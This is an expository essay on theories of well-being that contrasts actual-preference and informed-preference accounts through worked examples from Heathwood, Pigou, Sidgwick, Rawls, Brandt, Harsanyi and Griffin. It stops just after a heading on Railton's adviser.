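# Actual and Informed Preferences in Theories of Well-Being

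## What well-being is and the main theories of it

Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare or prudential value, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over what it consists in. Some say it is pleasure, and others say it is a list of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that improve a life whether or not the person cares about them. A third view, which became widely held only in the twentieth century, especially among economists, is that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer. Its supporters disagree about whether the preferences that count are the ones a person actually has, even when these rest on ignorance or mistakes, or the ones the person would have if they were informed. This dispute is hard to follow without some background, because people have used "good", "satisfaction" and "utility"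 in more than one sense.

### Good for someone

A life can be good in some respect without being good for the person who lives it. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood gives the example of Korva, a student who loves meat and has just studied the moral case against buying it from factory farms. Heathwood stipulates that the case is strong. If Korva goes on eating meat, she will seldom think about the matter again and will feel good about how she lives. If she becomes a vegetarian, she will enjoy her meals less, her family and friends will constantly tease her, she will see less of them, and her health will suffer because she doesn't know how to eat well on her new diet. The vegetarian life is morally better but worse for Korva. This doesn't settle which life she should choose, all things considered. Heathwood makes the same point about excellence, noting that someone who masters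 the jazz trombone may give up a good deal of well-being to do it.

"Good for" also differs from good simpliciter, which is being simply good rather than good for someone or something. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. G. E. Moore rejected this distinction in 1903, arguing that when I call pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good. Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, renews the attack by asking what the notion of "good for" adds. Someone might reason that we ought to promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, that only pleasure is good for individuals, and therefore that we ought to promote only pleasure. Someone else might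 reach the same conclusion without using "good for", from the claims that we ought to promote what is simply good and that only pleasure is simply good.

The encyclopedia's answer to Moore is that "it is good that I get pleasure" is an impersonal claim, and leaves out that well-being is special in being good for individuals. This dispute matters less to the debate about preferences than one might expect. Hurka has no objection to people using "good for you" to mean something that is simply good, is a state of you, and is good because, for example, it fulfils your desires. People who use the phrase this way still have to decide whether the relevant desires are the ones you have or the ones you would have if informed.

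### Constituents, causes and evidence

A constituent of well-being is something that makes a life go better in itself. Other things are connected with well-being only because they cause a constituent or are evidence of one. Suppose a woman drinks a cup of coffee, enjoys it, and reaches for the pot again. If pleasure is good in itself for her, the enjoyment is a constituent of her well-being and the coffee is a cause of it. Her reaching for the pot is evidence that she enjoyed the first cup, but adds nothing to her well-being by itself.

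To test whether something is a constituent of well-being, Heathwood imagines a person getting it without any of its usual effects or accompaniments, and asks whether it still seems good for them. A lottery winner who immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment seems no better off for having won. A person with no teeth gains nothing from seeing the dentist twice a year. So winning the lottery and visiting the dentist are not constituents of well-being, though they are usually useful.

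Preferences can be treated either as what well-being consists in or as evidence of it. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) defines preference theories as those on which getting what one prefers constitutes welfare. It contrasts them with the evidential view in Hausman and McPherson's *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), on which people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. Someone who holds the evidential view can use the same data about choices as a preference theorist but interpret them differently.

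### Three theories

A person who asks what well-being is may want a list of the things that are good for people or an explanation of what makes those things good. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, calls theories of the first kind enumerative and theories of the second kind explanatory. Fletcher illustrates the distinction by comparing the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the divine-command theory of ethics, which explains what makes any action wrong, namely that God forbids it.

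Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad in itself. Most hedonists add that pleasure is good because it is pleasant, but a philosopher could accept hedonism and give a different explanation, such as that pleasure is good because it fulfils human nature.

The preference theory, which many philosophers call the desire theory, is that a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. It has no fixed list of goods. Whatever a person prefers in the right way is good for them because they prefer it.

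According to the objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not they want them. Fletcher's own list contains achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. List theorists differ about what makes the items good. Some say that the items perfect human nature or meet basic needs, while others say that each advances well-being in its own way and that there is no further explanation.

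This three-way division goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and it has well-known faults. Fletcher argues that hedonism is really a list theory with one entry. If hedonism is true, a stray pleasure is good even for an ascetic who shuns pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul, just as knowledge would be good for him on a list theory whether or not he wanted it. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues that writers who use Parfit's scheme mostly overlook hybrid theories, which Parfit himself recognised and on which a benefit needs both a favourable attitude and an object worth having.

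In deciding where preferences belong in a theory of well-being, the explanations of why things are good for someone matter more than the lists of which things are. A hedonist and a preference theorist may agree that the coffee drinker's enjoyment was good for her. The hedonist thinks so because it was pleasant, and the preference theorist because she wanted it. They would disagree if she had felt the same pleasure without wanting it, assuming a pleasure can be unwanted.

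### Preference, satisfaction and the skier

To have a preference is to favour one state of affairs over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preference is comparative, whereas desire concerns one thing at a time. For example, a woman may desire coffee, and prefer drinking coffee to drinking tea. It is clearer to say that people rank the states of affairs that goods make possible than to say, as economists often do, that they rank bundles of goods. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to keep warm or build a shelter.

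For a preference theorist, a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Suppose a man wants his brother's operation to succeed. His preference is satisfied when the operation succeeds, even if it takes place on another continent and nobody has told him the result. If a hospital clerk wrongly tells him that all went well, he feels satisfied, but his preference is not satisfied. Fumagalli and other preference theorists allow that people usually feel pleased to learn that they have got what they wanted, but they do not make the benefit depend on that pleasure. This is one reason why people who think that a life of perfect illusion would be a poor one have turned from hedonism to preference theories.

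Not every satisfied desire looks like a benefit, though. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes a woman who wants it to snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. She has to cancel the trip, and it snows anyway. The snow satisfies her desire but does her no good.

The usual remedy is to count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, and to exclude instrumental desires, which are desires for something as a means to something else. The skier wanted snow only as a means. She presumably wanted the skiing, or the enjoyment of it, for its own sake, and she didn't get that. Heathwood notes that most theorists accept this restriction without much argument and that it may exclude too much. If a father hopes to see straight As on his son's report card and then sees them, that seems good for him, even though his desire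 may well have been instrumental. A preference theorist could answer that the father also wants, for its own sake, that his son do well, and that the As are part of doing well and not just a means to it. That answer works for some fathers but is less convincing for one who cares about the grades only because they might lead to a university place. In his case, though, it is also less clear that the report card has done him any good yet.

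### How preference became central

Heathwood credits the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick with what may be the first in-depth discussion of the desire theory, in *The Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick thought the theory was more promising if it was based on what a person would desire with full foresight rather than on what they actually desire, though he ultimately did not accept even that version. Economists drew instead on his observation that the strength of a desire need not match the amount of pleasure from fulfilling it.

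The observation was awkward for economics, because economists could get at desires far more easily than at pleasures. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* treats utility as the counterpart of desire, and measures desire indirectly, by the price a person will pay. A. C. Pigou, Marshall's successor at Cambridge, saw the gap this left. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) he took the elements of welfare to be states of consciousness, and restricted his study to the part of welfare that economists could relate to money. But the money a person offers for a thing, he pointed out, measures how strongly they desire it and not how much satisfaction it will give them. Write $D$ for strength of desire and $S$ for the resulting satisfaction. Economists may read the satisfactions from two goods, $A$ and $B$, off the prices a person would pay only if

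$$\frac{D_A}{D_B} = \frac{S_A}{S_B}.$$

Pigou thought this held well enough for food, clothing and most other things bought for personal use, but failed badly for the future. Someone who discounts future satisfactions at 5 per cent a year will work for a reward ten years away rather than one today only if the same effort yields about 1.63 times ($1.05^{10}$) as much satisfaction. He called such a preference irrational and blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", a habit of seeing distant pleasures on a reduced scale. He thought a person who follows it ends up with less welfare. An economist who identifies welfare with getting what one now prefers cannot count this as a loss. To do so, the economist would have to appeal to the person's later preferences, or to the preferences they would have if they saw the future clearly.

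Pigou kept this view of welfare for the rest of his career. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) holds that a person's welfare consists in their satisfactions, meaning something in their consciousness, and not in a preferred state of affairs coming about. He treats choice as a test of which satisfaction the chooser expects to be greater, and he criticizes economists who use "utility" both for satisfaction and for what he calls desiredness. He imagines two students, alike in temperament, who make the same tour of Europe, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels. Each is used to his circumstances, and Pigou sees no reason to think the rich one has a better time, though either might prefer more money to less at any given moment.

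By then many economists had moved the other way. Vilfredo Pareto had argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank their options. *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* connects the change with behaviourism, the doctrine in psychology that scientists can study only how people behave, not how they feel. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could compare one person's happiness with another's. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, most economists did not follow him that far, but preference had replaced pleasure as the basic notion. A "utility function" was now a set of numbers representing a person's ranking, and high utility no longer implied any feeling.

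Welfare economists after Pigou stopped treating preference satisfaction as a sign of well-being and came to regard it as well-being itself. John Harsanyi, for example, made a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate criterion of what is good for them, and from the 1960s a growing number of philosophers defended related views. This change needs a further argument, because the difficulty of measuring pleasure gives economists a reason to measure something else but doesn't show that what they measure instead is what makes a life go well. Economists also didn't all move towards this view. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, dispute the common belief that, until recent decades, economists took the welfare of a society to depend only on its members' preference rankings.

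Sidgwick's correction and the economists' practice can lead to different conclusions about what is good for a person when she lacks relevant knowledge. An actual preference is one a person has, given her present beliefs and experience. An informed preference is one she would have if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant non-evaluative facts, such as how a thing tastes or what it will do to her health. Suppose the coffee drinker has never tried tea and has no wish to, but would prefer it to coffee if she knew the taste. Coffee is better for her if her actual preferences settle the matter, and tea is better if her informed preferences do. Someone who requires both kinds of preference cannot call either drink better for her on these grounds, while a hedonist considers only which she would enjoy more. These views differ on whether actual preferences, informed preferences, both, or neither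 are part of what well-being is.

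## The actual-preference theory and mistaken desires

The simplest of these views counts only a person's actual preferences and makes no correction for ignorance or poor judgement. Philosophers call it actualist, in contrast with idealising theories, which count what the person would want under better conditions. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, breaks it into three claims. Whenever a person gets something they intrinsically desire, this is good in itself for them, and whenever they fail to get it, this is bad in itself. How good or bad it is depends only on the strength of the desire. The well-being in a life, or in any stretch of a life, is the total. If $s_i$ is the strength of desire $i$, then

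$$W = \sum_{i\ \text{satisfied}} s_i \;-\; \sum_{j\ \text{frustrated}} s_j .$$

The theory has changed little since. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) states it as two claims: only fulfilled and frustrated desires raise or lower well-being non-instrumentally, and they do so in proportion to their strength. It limits both claims to desires relevant to well-being, so defenders can still argue about which desires those are.

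Heathwood adds a condition he calls concurrence, which requires that the person still want the thing when they have it. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, after losing interest, has not had a satisfied desire in the sense that counts for well-being. The benefit depends on how long the wanting and the having overlap and how strong the desire is during that time, not on how long the person wanted fame beforehand. Since strength can change from one moment to the next, Heathwood treats a lasting desire as a series of momentary ones, each with its own strength, and adds them up.

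A summative theory adds up the satisfaction of separate desires, while a global theory counts only what a person wants for their life as a whole or a large part of it.

### The cherry pie

Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie would satisfy his desire, but it would not be in his interests. Restricting the theory to intrinsic desires doesn't help, because he wants the pie for its own sake. The philosopher James Griffin called this sort of objection "overwhelming", and the standard response is to count informed desires instead of actual ones.

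Heathwood thinks the objection confuses two senses in which a desire can be called defective. Satisfying the desire may be bad overall, meaning that the person's life would be worse than if they hadn't satisfied it. Or satisfying it may be bad in itself, meaning that of two lives exactly alike except for this satisfaction, the one that contains it is worse. An actualist can agree that eating the pie is bad overall, because it frustrates other desires, and has to deny only that it is bad in itself.

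Suppose the man also wants to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike later that day, but eating the pie will make him ill and keep him at home. The numbers below are invented, and each is the total strength of a desire for the day.

| Desire | Strength | If he eats | If he abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| To eat the pie | 8 | +8 | −8 |
| Not to feel sick | 9 | −9 | +9 |
| To go on the hike | 4 | −4 | +4 |
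| Total | | −5 | +5 |

Abstaining is better for him by 10 units, so the theory gives the right answer without any reference to what he would want if he knew about the allergy. To find the value of eating the pie in itself, we can look only at the moment just after the last mouthful, before he feels ill. At that point he is at +8 if he has eaten and −8 if he hasn't. Heathwood applies this test to a thirsty person beside a polluted river. If we compare only the few minutes before the illness begins, the person seems better off drinking than staying thirsty. I think that is right, and the original objection got most of its force from the illness.

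The reply has two advantages over idealisation. It doesn't depend on the guess that an informed person would lose the desire, and some people go on craving food they know will make them ill. It also works when more information wouldn't change the desire. In another of Heathwood's examples, a person knows they need a tooth drilled but still can't bring themselves to want to go. The actualist can say that staying away is bad overall because of the toothache and the meals they won't be able to eat. The theory also implies, correctly, that skipping the appointment would be better for them if they were going to die just after it anyway.

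But the answer in the pie case depends on the numbers, since abstaining is better only if the other two desires together are stronger than the craving. If the craving had a strength of 14, eating would come to +1 and abstaining to −1, so the theory would favour eating. That may be the right result for a man who would gladly put up with a bad afternoon for the sake of the pie, but it is harder to accept for a man who would be appalled to learn what he was about to do to himself. An actualist has no way to discount his craving on the ground that he felt it in ignorance.

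### The orphan monk

In the pie case, the man's mistake later results in frustrated desires, but not every mistake does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very sheltered orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age. He can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener at a grange. He has no conception of what either job would be like, so he chooses to stay. His life might well have gone better outside, but he never wanted to cook or garden, so he has no frustrated desire to set against the satisfactions of being a monk.

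The encyclopedia uses this case against the global theory, and the objection is serious, because the monk's only desire about his life as a whole is to stay where he is, and that desire is satisfied. A summative theorist can reply with Heathwood's definition, on which whether a choice is bad overall depends on how the chosen life compares with the life the person would otherwise have led, including the desires he would have had in it. Suppose the monk's satisfied desires in the monastery add up to 30, with no frustrated desires to subtract. As a gardener he would come to care about the soil, the seasons and the people he worked with. If those satisfactions added up to 45, and homesickness took away 5, his total would be 40. Staying is then a mistake that leaves him 10 units worse off, even though he never feels the loss on any day in the monastery.

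This reply uses "actual" in a different sense from the one a reader might expect. The desires that count in favour of gardening are those the monk would actually have if he left, not those he has when he chooses. They also differ from his informed desires, which are the ones he would have if he stayed as he is and learned what gardening is like. A vivid description of a gardener's day might not appeal to him, yet after a year of the work he might love it. According to the encyclopedia, a desire theory must count only desires the person really has, so giving someone a thing they would want if informed, but don't want now, does not benefit them. The summative reply meets this requirement because the monk, once he is a gardener, wants what he gets.

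It has two weaknesses. First, it counts acquiring new desires as a gain whenever they will be satisfied, which is a problem in the case of drugs that create a craving and then relieve it. Second, it measures the gardener's life by how strongly he wants what is in it, when our reason for thinking he should leave was that he would enjoy himself. A placid gardener might enjoy every day yet want nothing as intensely as a fervent monk wants to pray. Heathwood, who argues elsewhere in the same work that sensory pleasure consists in having a desire satisfied, would reject this description of the gardener. If Heathwood is right about pleasure, the theory already counts the gardener's enjoyment. But someone who thinks that pleasure is a feeling, and that a person can have it with little or no desire for it, will think the actualist has left out what made the garden attractive.

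### Whether subjectivists need to idealise

Actualists are subjectivists, who hold that how well a person's life goes depends entirely on that person's favourable attitudes. In *Well-Being and Moral Constraints*, Fritts quotes Eden Lin's definition of subjectivism. On this definition, something is basically good for you if and only if, and because, it satisfies a favourable attitude that you have under the right conditions, and how good it is depends on how strong the attitude is. "Basically" limits the definition to constituents of well-being. "Under the right conditions" leaves open the question that divides actualists from idealisers.

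In a 2019 article, summarised in Lin (2021) in *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin argues that subjectivists need not idealise by counting only the attitudes a person would have if fully informed, fully rational or otherwise improved. This is consistent with some subjectivists idealising for other reasons. Lin is not a subjectivist. Lin rejects nearly all existing subjectivist theories because of what they imply about the well-being of newborn infants, and leans towards an objective list. But Lin expects one item on the list to be something like getting what you want or achieving your goals, and a list theorist who includes that item still has to say whether the wants are actual or idealised.

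Stéphane Lemaire goes further than Lin and argues that subjectivists should not idealise at all. Lemaire's position is stricter than Heathwood's because it leaves out concurrence. Suppose a young man is set on becoming a philosopher but has a badly mistaken idea of the work. He will lose interest soon after he starts, and he gets annoyed with anyone who tries to warn him. On Heathwood's theory, the career will do him no good once he has stopped wanting it. A strict actualist says the career is good for him now, because it matters to him now, and that people who treat his enthusiasm as worthless are ignoring part of his good.

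A strict actualist can still criticise what the young man wants, but on grounds of well-being can appeal only to the young man's own desires. One can point out that his desire rests on a misunderstanding and will probably end in disappointment, or that it conflicts with other things he wants more. These are reasons for him to change his desires, since different ones would give him a better life later on, but they do not show that what he wants now is worthless to him. One can also judge his goal by moral or intellectual standards, but those are not standards of well-being.

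I doubt that actualists need to be this strict. While the young man looks forward to his career, he doesn't yet have it, so on the usual definition he has no satisfied desire. He may enjoy the prospect, but a hedonist can count that enjoyment too. We can also explain why it is wrong to brush his wishes aside without saying that the career is good for him. We generally think we should let adults make their own choices, even when we are fairly sure they won't benefit. For instance, we respect a person's wish to give away money they could have used. This counts against the reply a strict actualist would give, that respecting someone's wishes makes little sense if what they wish for is no good to them.

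### Adaptive and manipulated preferences

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms because what they wanted has become impossible or was never open to them. The usual example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Some adaptation is sensible. Most children who want to be astronauts grow up to want something else, and they are probably better off for it. Philosophers worry about the cases in which people adapt to poverty or oppression and come to want no more than they are allowed.

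Suppose a woman wants to go to university, with a desire of strength 8, and her family forbids it. On the actual-preference theory, her well-being is −8 while the desire lasts. If she stops caring after some years, it rises to 0, and if she comes to want the life at home that her family chose for her, with a strength of 5, it rises to +5. She has then gained 13 units, although nobody has given her anything. This is why actualism seems to imply that resignation can be good for people.

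The theory also implies that she would have been at +8 if her family had let her go while she still wanted to. So it ranks resignation above frustration but below being allowed to go, and an actualist can say that the family made her worse off. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, defends a similar conclusion, that an actualist can explain why the well-being of people with adaptive attitudes should not be limited to what satisfies those attitudes. Lemaire thinks adaptive preferences are a reason to reject idealisation, whereas many subjectivists have thought they are a reason to adopt it.

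This defence works only if the adapted desire is weaker than the one it replaced. If the woman comes to want her life at home with a strength of 10, the theory implies that she is better off than she would have been at university. Heathwood's discussion of unrefined tastes shows the difficulty. Heathwood compares someone who likes Muzak and mashed potatoes with a twin who likes Mozart and fine cooking. The twin may be better off, because people tire of Muzak and because desires for wonderful things tend to be stronger. But Heathwood adds that a person who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off keeping the cheaper tastes. This is good advice about concerts, but the same reasoning implies that a woman whose family will never change its mind should want less, and the theory has no way to distinguish the two cases. An actualist can say that her family has treated her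 unjustly, but the critic thinks that they have also harmed her and that she is still harmed after she gives up.

Manipulated preferences are those that other people produce in someone by bypassing his judgement, such as through brainwashing or relentless advertising. Heathwood's example is a late-night viewer of infomercials who now wants nothing more than a Flowbee, a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner. Often such a person loses interest once it arrives, and concurrence then implies that he gains nothing. In other cases he likes the device but has spent money he needed, so buying it was bad for him overall. If he can afford it and stays pleased with it, Heathwood says it has made him better off, however he came to want it.

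Some people will object that he doesn't really want the Flowbee, or that the desire is not his own. Heathwood replies that this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of his other desires, in which case satisfying it may well be bad overall. This reply works well for the Flowbee but poorly for thorough brainwashing, because someone who replaces all of a person's desires leaves nothing for the new ones to conflict with. Heathwood's account therefore implies that the new desires are inauthentic only if the brainwashing is incomplete.

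*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, in which a machine performs minor neurosurgery that makes a person desire everything that actually happens. Afterwards they approve of whatever happens, never try to change anything, and sink into lethargy. Nearly all their desires are satisfied, so the summative theory seems to imply that they should have the operation. The case is a counterpart to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users a simulated world that matches their desires. Unlike those users, people who have been through the desire machine really get what they want.

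An actualist might answer that such a lethargic person can't want anything very strongly, so the total would be low even though many of their desires are satisfied. This reply assumes that strong desires move people to act. Mariqueo-Russell, who defends the desire theory, argues that desires don't always motivate in proportion to their strength. And a person who already has what they want has no need to act.

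The paper considers another reply, that a change of desires is rational only if it makes them more coherent, and that the operation is too abrupt to count as an extension of what the person wanted before. This standard excludes too much, because an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those they had at five, yet growing up is not irrational. It also allows too much, because a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, yet most of us think they would be better off wanting something. Besides, the reply shows at most that people should not enter the machine. It does not refute the claim that those who have entered are better off, which the actualist needed to avoid.

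The paper itself proposes weighting each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth desiring. A person who comes to want every injustice that occurs then benefits little from having those desires satisfied. What is fitting may vary between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog, but not its owner, to want dog food. Even so, the proposal gives up pure subjectivism, because it judges a person's desires by a standard that does not come from those desires. A theorist could also use it to say that the woman whose family kept her at home benefits less from her adapted life than the strength of her desire suggests, but only by showing that a life at home is less worth wanting than a degree. For many women it isn't, and the problem in her case seems to be how she came to want that life.

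Other theorists try to deal with adaptation by counting only desires that meet stricter conditions, such as being informed, rational or autonomous. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that such conditions may encourage governments to override what people actually want. This worry is real, but it concerns how people would use the theory. One can hold that a woman's adapted preferences are a poor guide to her good and still deny that anyone may force her to live differently. Lemaire objects more directly to the theory, arguing that it is a mistake to erase or replace adaptive attitudes by appeal to autonomy or any other ideal condition. If the woman came to care about her garden and her friendships only because she had to stay at home, a theory that excludes her adapted desires implies that neither does her any good.

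## The informed-preference theory and the ideal adviser

An idealising theorist does not have to dismiss the woman's love of her garden because of how it began. On the informed-preference theory, the standard idealising view, one thing is better for her than another if and only if she would prefer it if she were informed. The theory excludes preferences that depend on ignorance or error and includes those she lacks only because of ignorance.

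### Building the informed self

The construction starts with the person's own tastes and temperament and adds facts. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7 p.m. train and prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly thinks he has to. He could leave at half past six, and would otherwise rather stay at home longer. Once he knows how long the journey takes, he no longer prefers to leave at six, but he still wants to catch the train and still likes being at home. Ahmed's mistake is about means, so a theory limited to intrinsic desires could already deal with it. Idealisation matters more for things people want for their own sake, like the cherry pie.

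Knowing a fact may not change what a person wants if he doesn't take it in. A man can want champagne while knowing that it will disagree with him. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, explains that the man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them now, so they have too little influence on his present desire. Theorists therefore require vivid appreciation as well as knowledge, meaning that he imagines the after-effects with the force they will have when they come.

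The theorist next removes errors of reasoning. Someone might prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. These preferences can't all track what is better for that person, because ice cream would then be better for them than itself, which is impossible. More facts about desserts may not break the cycle, so the theorist also requires minimal consistency and competence in choosing means to ends. The theorist then looks at what the improved person prefers.

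Greaves and Lederman point out that the conditions of information and rationality must not rest on prior claims about what is better or worse for the person. If being "fully informed" included knowing that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless, the theorist would be relying on some other theory of well-being. They also note that idealisers disagree about whether a person's fundamental values may change during idealisation. Some hold those values fixed, which could mean that no amount of information about gardening would count in favour of the orphan monk's leaving. Others accept whatever values he would end up with.

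### Sidgwick and Rawls

Sidgwick begins with Hobbes's idea that people call good whatever they desire, and limits it to what a person wants for its own sake and for themselves. He argues that even then the object of a desire is only an apparent good, since getting it may disappoint. In his corrected sense, a thing is desirable if the person would desire it when they could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like.

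He also requires that the person judge the thing to be attainable, a condition that later versions often leave out. Prudent people curb their wishes for fine weather or great fame when these are out of reach, but they don't think these things any less good. The condition bears on adaptive preferences. The woman whose family kept her from university may have stopped wanting to go because it was hopeless, and she might want to again if she thought she could.

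That formula covers one object at a time. Sidgwick considers defining a person's good on the whole as what they would seek if they foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of seeking it. He rejects this because a way of living can change a person's desires so thoroughly that they never regret it. A man may die as content as a pig when he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defines a person's good on the whole as what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to them, including those they don't take.

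Sidgwick says that this account brings in no judgement of value, only facts about what someone would want. But he preferred to interpret a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they had only their own existence to consider. That interpretation includes a dictate of reason, so it goes beyond a pure preference theory.

John Rawls applied the factual formula to whole plans of life. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) holds that a plan is rational for a person if it passes two tests. First, it must be consistent with principles of rational choice, such as using effective means and favouring the plan more likely to achieve one's aims. Several plans usually pass this test. The second test identifies the person's good, which is the plan they would choose from among these after careful reflection, with full knowledge of the facts and of what it would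 be like to carry out each plan.

Rawls adds that the person makes no errors of calculation and does not misunderstand what they really want. They also do not discount later parts of life merely because they are later, which rules out the preference that Pigou blamed on a defective telescopic faculty. Someone who does the best they can with limited information follows a subjectively rational plan, and has no reason to blame themselves if it goes badly. But their real good is the plan they would have chosen with full information.

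Rawls also allows people to criticise their desires by looking at where they came from, an idea he credits to Richard Brandt. An aversion may go back to a childhood accident, or a craving to a period of severe deprivation. But Rawls still counts a desire with a bad origin as rational if it fits into a rational plan and improves the plan. The woman's garden could therefore count as part of her good, however she came to care about it.

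### Brandt's test and Harsanyi's addict

Brandt's own version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires one at a time, rather than relying on what a person would choose, by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, without influence from evaluative language, personal prestige, rewards, punishments or induced relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this exposure or arise from it, and irrational if it would disappear. Brandt proposed that "rationally desired" could replace "good" in serious discussion.

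This test has the advantage of turning a question about value into one about psychology. But a deeply ingrained desire may survive any number of facts, and Brandt accepted that such desires count as rational. Sennett's examples are a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Sennett thinks the reply that these people have not really appreciated the facts is either speculation or assumes what Brandt has to show.

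Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that the facts don't affect. The alcoholic's craving would then not count as rational, but neither would many harmless tastes. If a woman likes coffee and no fact about coffee makes her like it more or less, her taste would also be non-rational, yet her morning cup seems good for her.

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, handles addiction differently. He infers people's actual preferences from their choices and statements, and calls an actual preference mistaken if it conflicts with their informed preference, the one they would have if they made full use of all relevant information. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which is useless against it, because he doesn't know that A is the best treatment. Ron actually prefers B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thinks welfare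 economics and ethics should go by the informed preference, partly because it is still Ron's own. He sees no rational ground for defining one person's interests by another person's values.

An addict may already have all the facts. He knows that the drug threatens his health, work and family life, that he enjoys it, and that withdrawal would be miserable. For Harsanyi, his informed preference depends on his own judgement after careful reflection. If he concludes that he should break the habit, and shows that he means it by seeking medical help, his informed preference is to quit, even if he gives in whenever the urge comes. If he concludes instead that he is better off with the drug, his informed preference is to keep taking it. Most dying patients in severe pain would presumably want to keep their painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones because he preferred to suffer and think clearly.

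This treatment depends on separating preference from desire. In another of Harsanyi's examples, Jack has decided to give up smoking but usually lights up when he feels the urge. His desire to smoke is stronger in the sense that he acts on it, and he may also feel it more intensely. But he would rather have his wish to quit satisfied, and Harsanyi counts this preference. Harsanyi therefore objects to Brandt's test, because an addict whose craving persists after repeated exposure to facts still has every reason to try medication or hypnosis.

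Harsanyi is surely right about Jack, but his wording raises a difficulty. The addict's considered judgement is that he would be "better off" without the drug, and being better off is what the theory has to explain. The theory can avoid this by having the addict compare in detail a life with the drug and a life without it, and report which he prefers. He can do that without a view about what well-being is.

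Another of Harsanyi's requirements is harder to defend. He excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. The hand-washer's wish to stop is good evidence of compulsion. But Harsanyi also excludes the preference of Rawls's man who spends his life counting blades of grass, because he thinks that the more pointless behaviour seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. If the man shows no inner conflict, Harsanyi is excluding his preference mainly because an observer has a low opinion of grass-counting, and a preference theorist is not entitled to use that opinion.

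| Version | What the theorist assesses | Conditions | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Every course of conduct open to the person | Accurate foresight, adequately imagined now | The desire that results overall |
| Rawls | Whole plans of life | Full information, correct reasoning, no discounting for time alone | The plan the person would choose |
| Brandt | Single intrinsic desires | Repeated, vivid exposure to facts without evaluative pressure | Whether the desire survives or arises |
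| Harsanyi | Preferences between alternatives | All relevant information, fully used, and a genuine preference | The person's considered judgement |

### Griffin's caviar

All these versions change the person whose preferences they consult, and James Griffin showed in 1986 that this causes a problem. If he fully understood everything he could want, he would want many things he doesn't want now. But without the education that understanding requires, he might get nothing out of them. "You would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", he wrote, unless it was part of some sensible training for his palate. As Heathwood says, the caviar might be very good for the informed Griffin, but a theory of well-being must also cover what is good for the actual one.

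The same problem arises with preferences for things other than food. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. It doesn't follow that the labourer would benefit from being given a difficult theorem to prove. In these cases, the informed self who would want the thing never comes into existence. The orphan monk, by contrast, would really acquire a gardener's desires if he left the monastery.

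Harsanyi replies that Griffin has described the informed preference carelessly. What the informed Griffin likes is caviar eaten with a trained palate, and he has no liking for caviar eaten with an untrained one. If bread stands for some ordinary food that Griffin already enjoys, his informed ranking might be

$$\text{caviar, trained palate} \;\succ\; \text{bread, untrained palate} \;\succ\; \text{caviar, untrained palate}.$$

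Griffin's palate is untrained, so only the last two options are open to him tonight, and the theory now gives the right answer. This is a good reply, but it changes the informed person's task. The informed person now has to consider what it is like to lack his own tastes and form a preference about that condition, because his tastes alone no longer reveal what is good for Griffin.

### Railton's adviser

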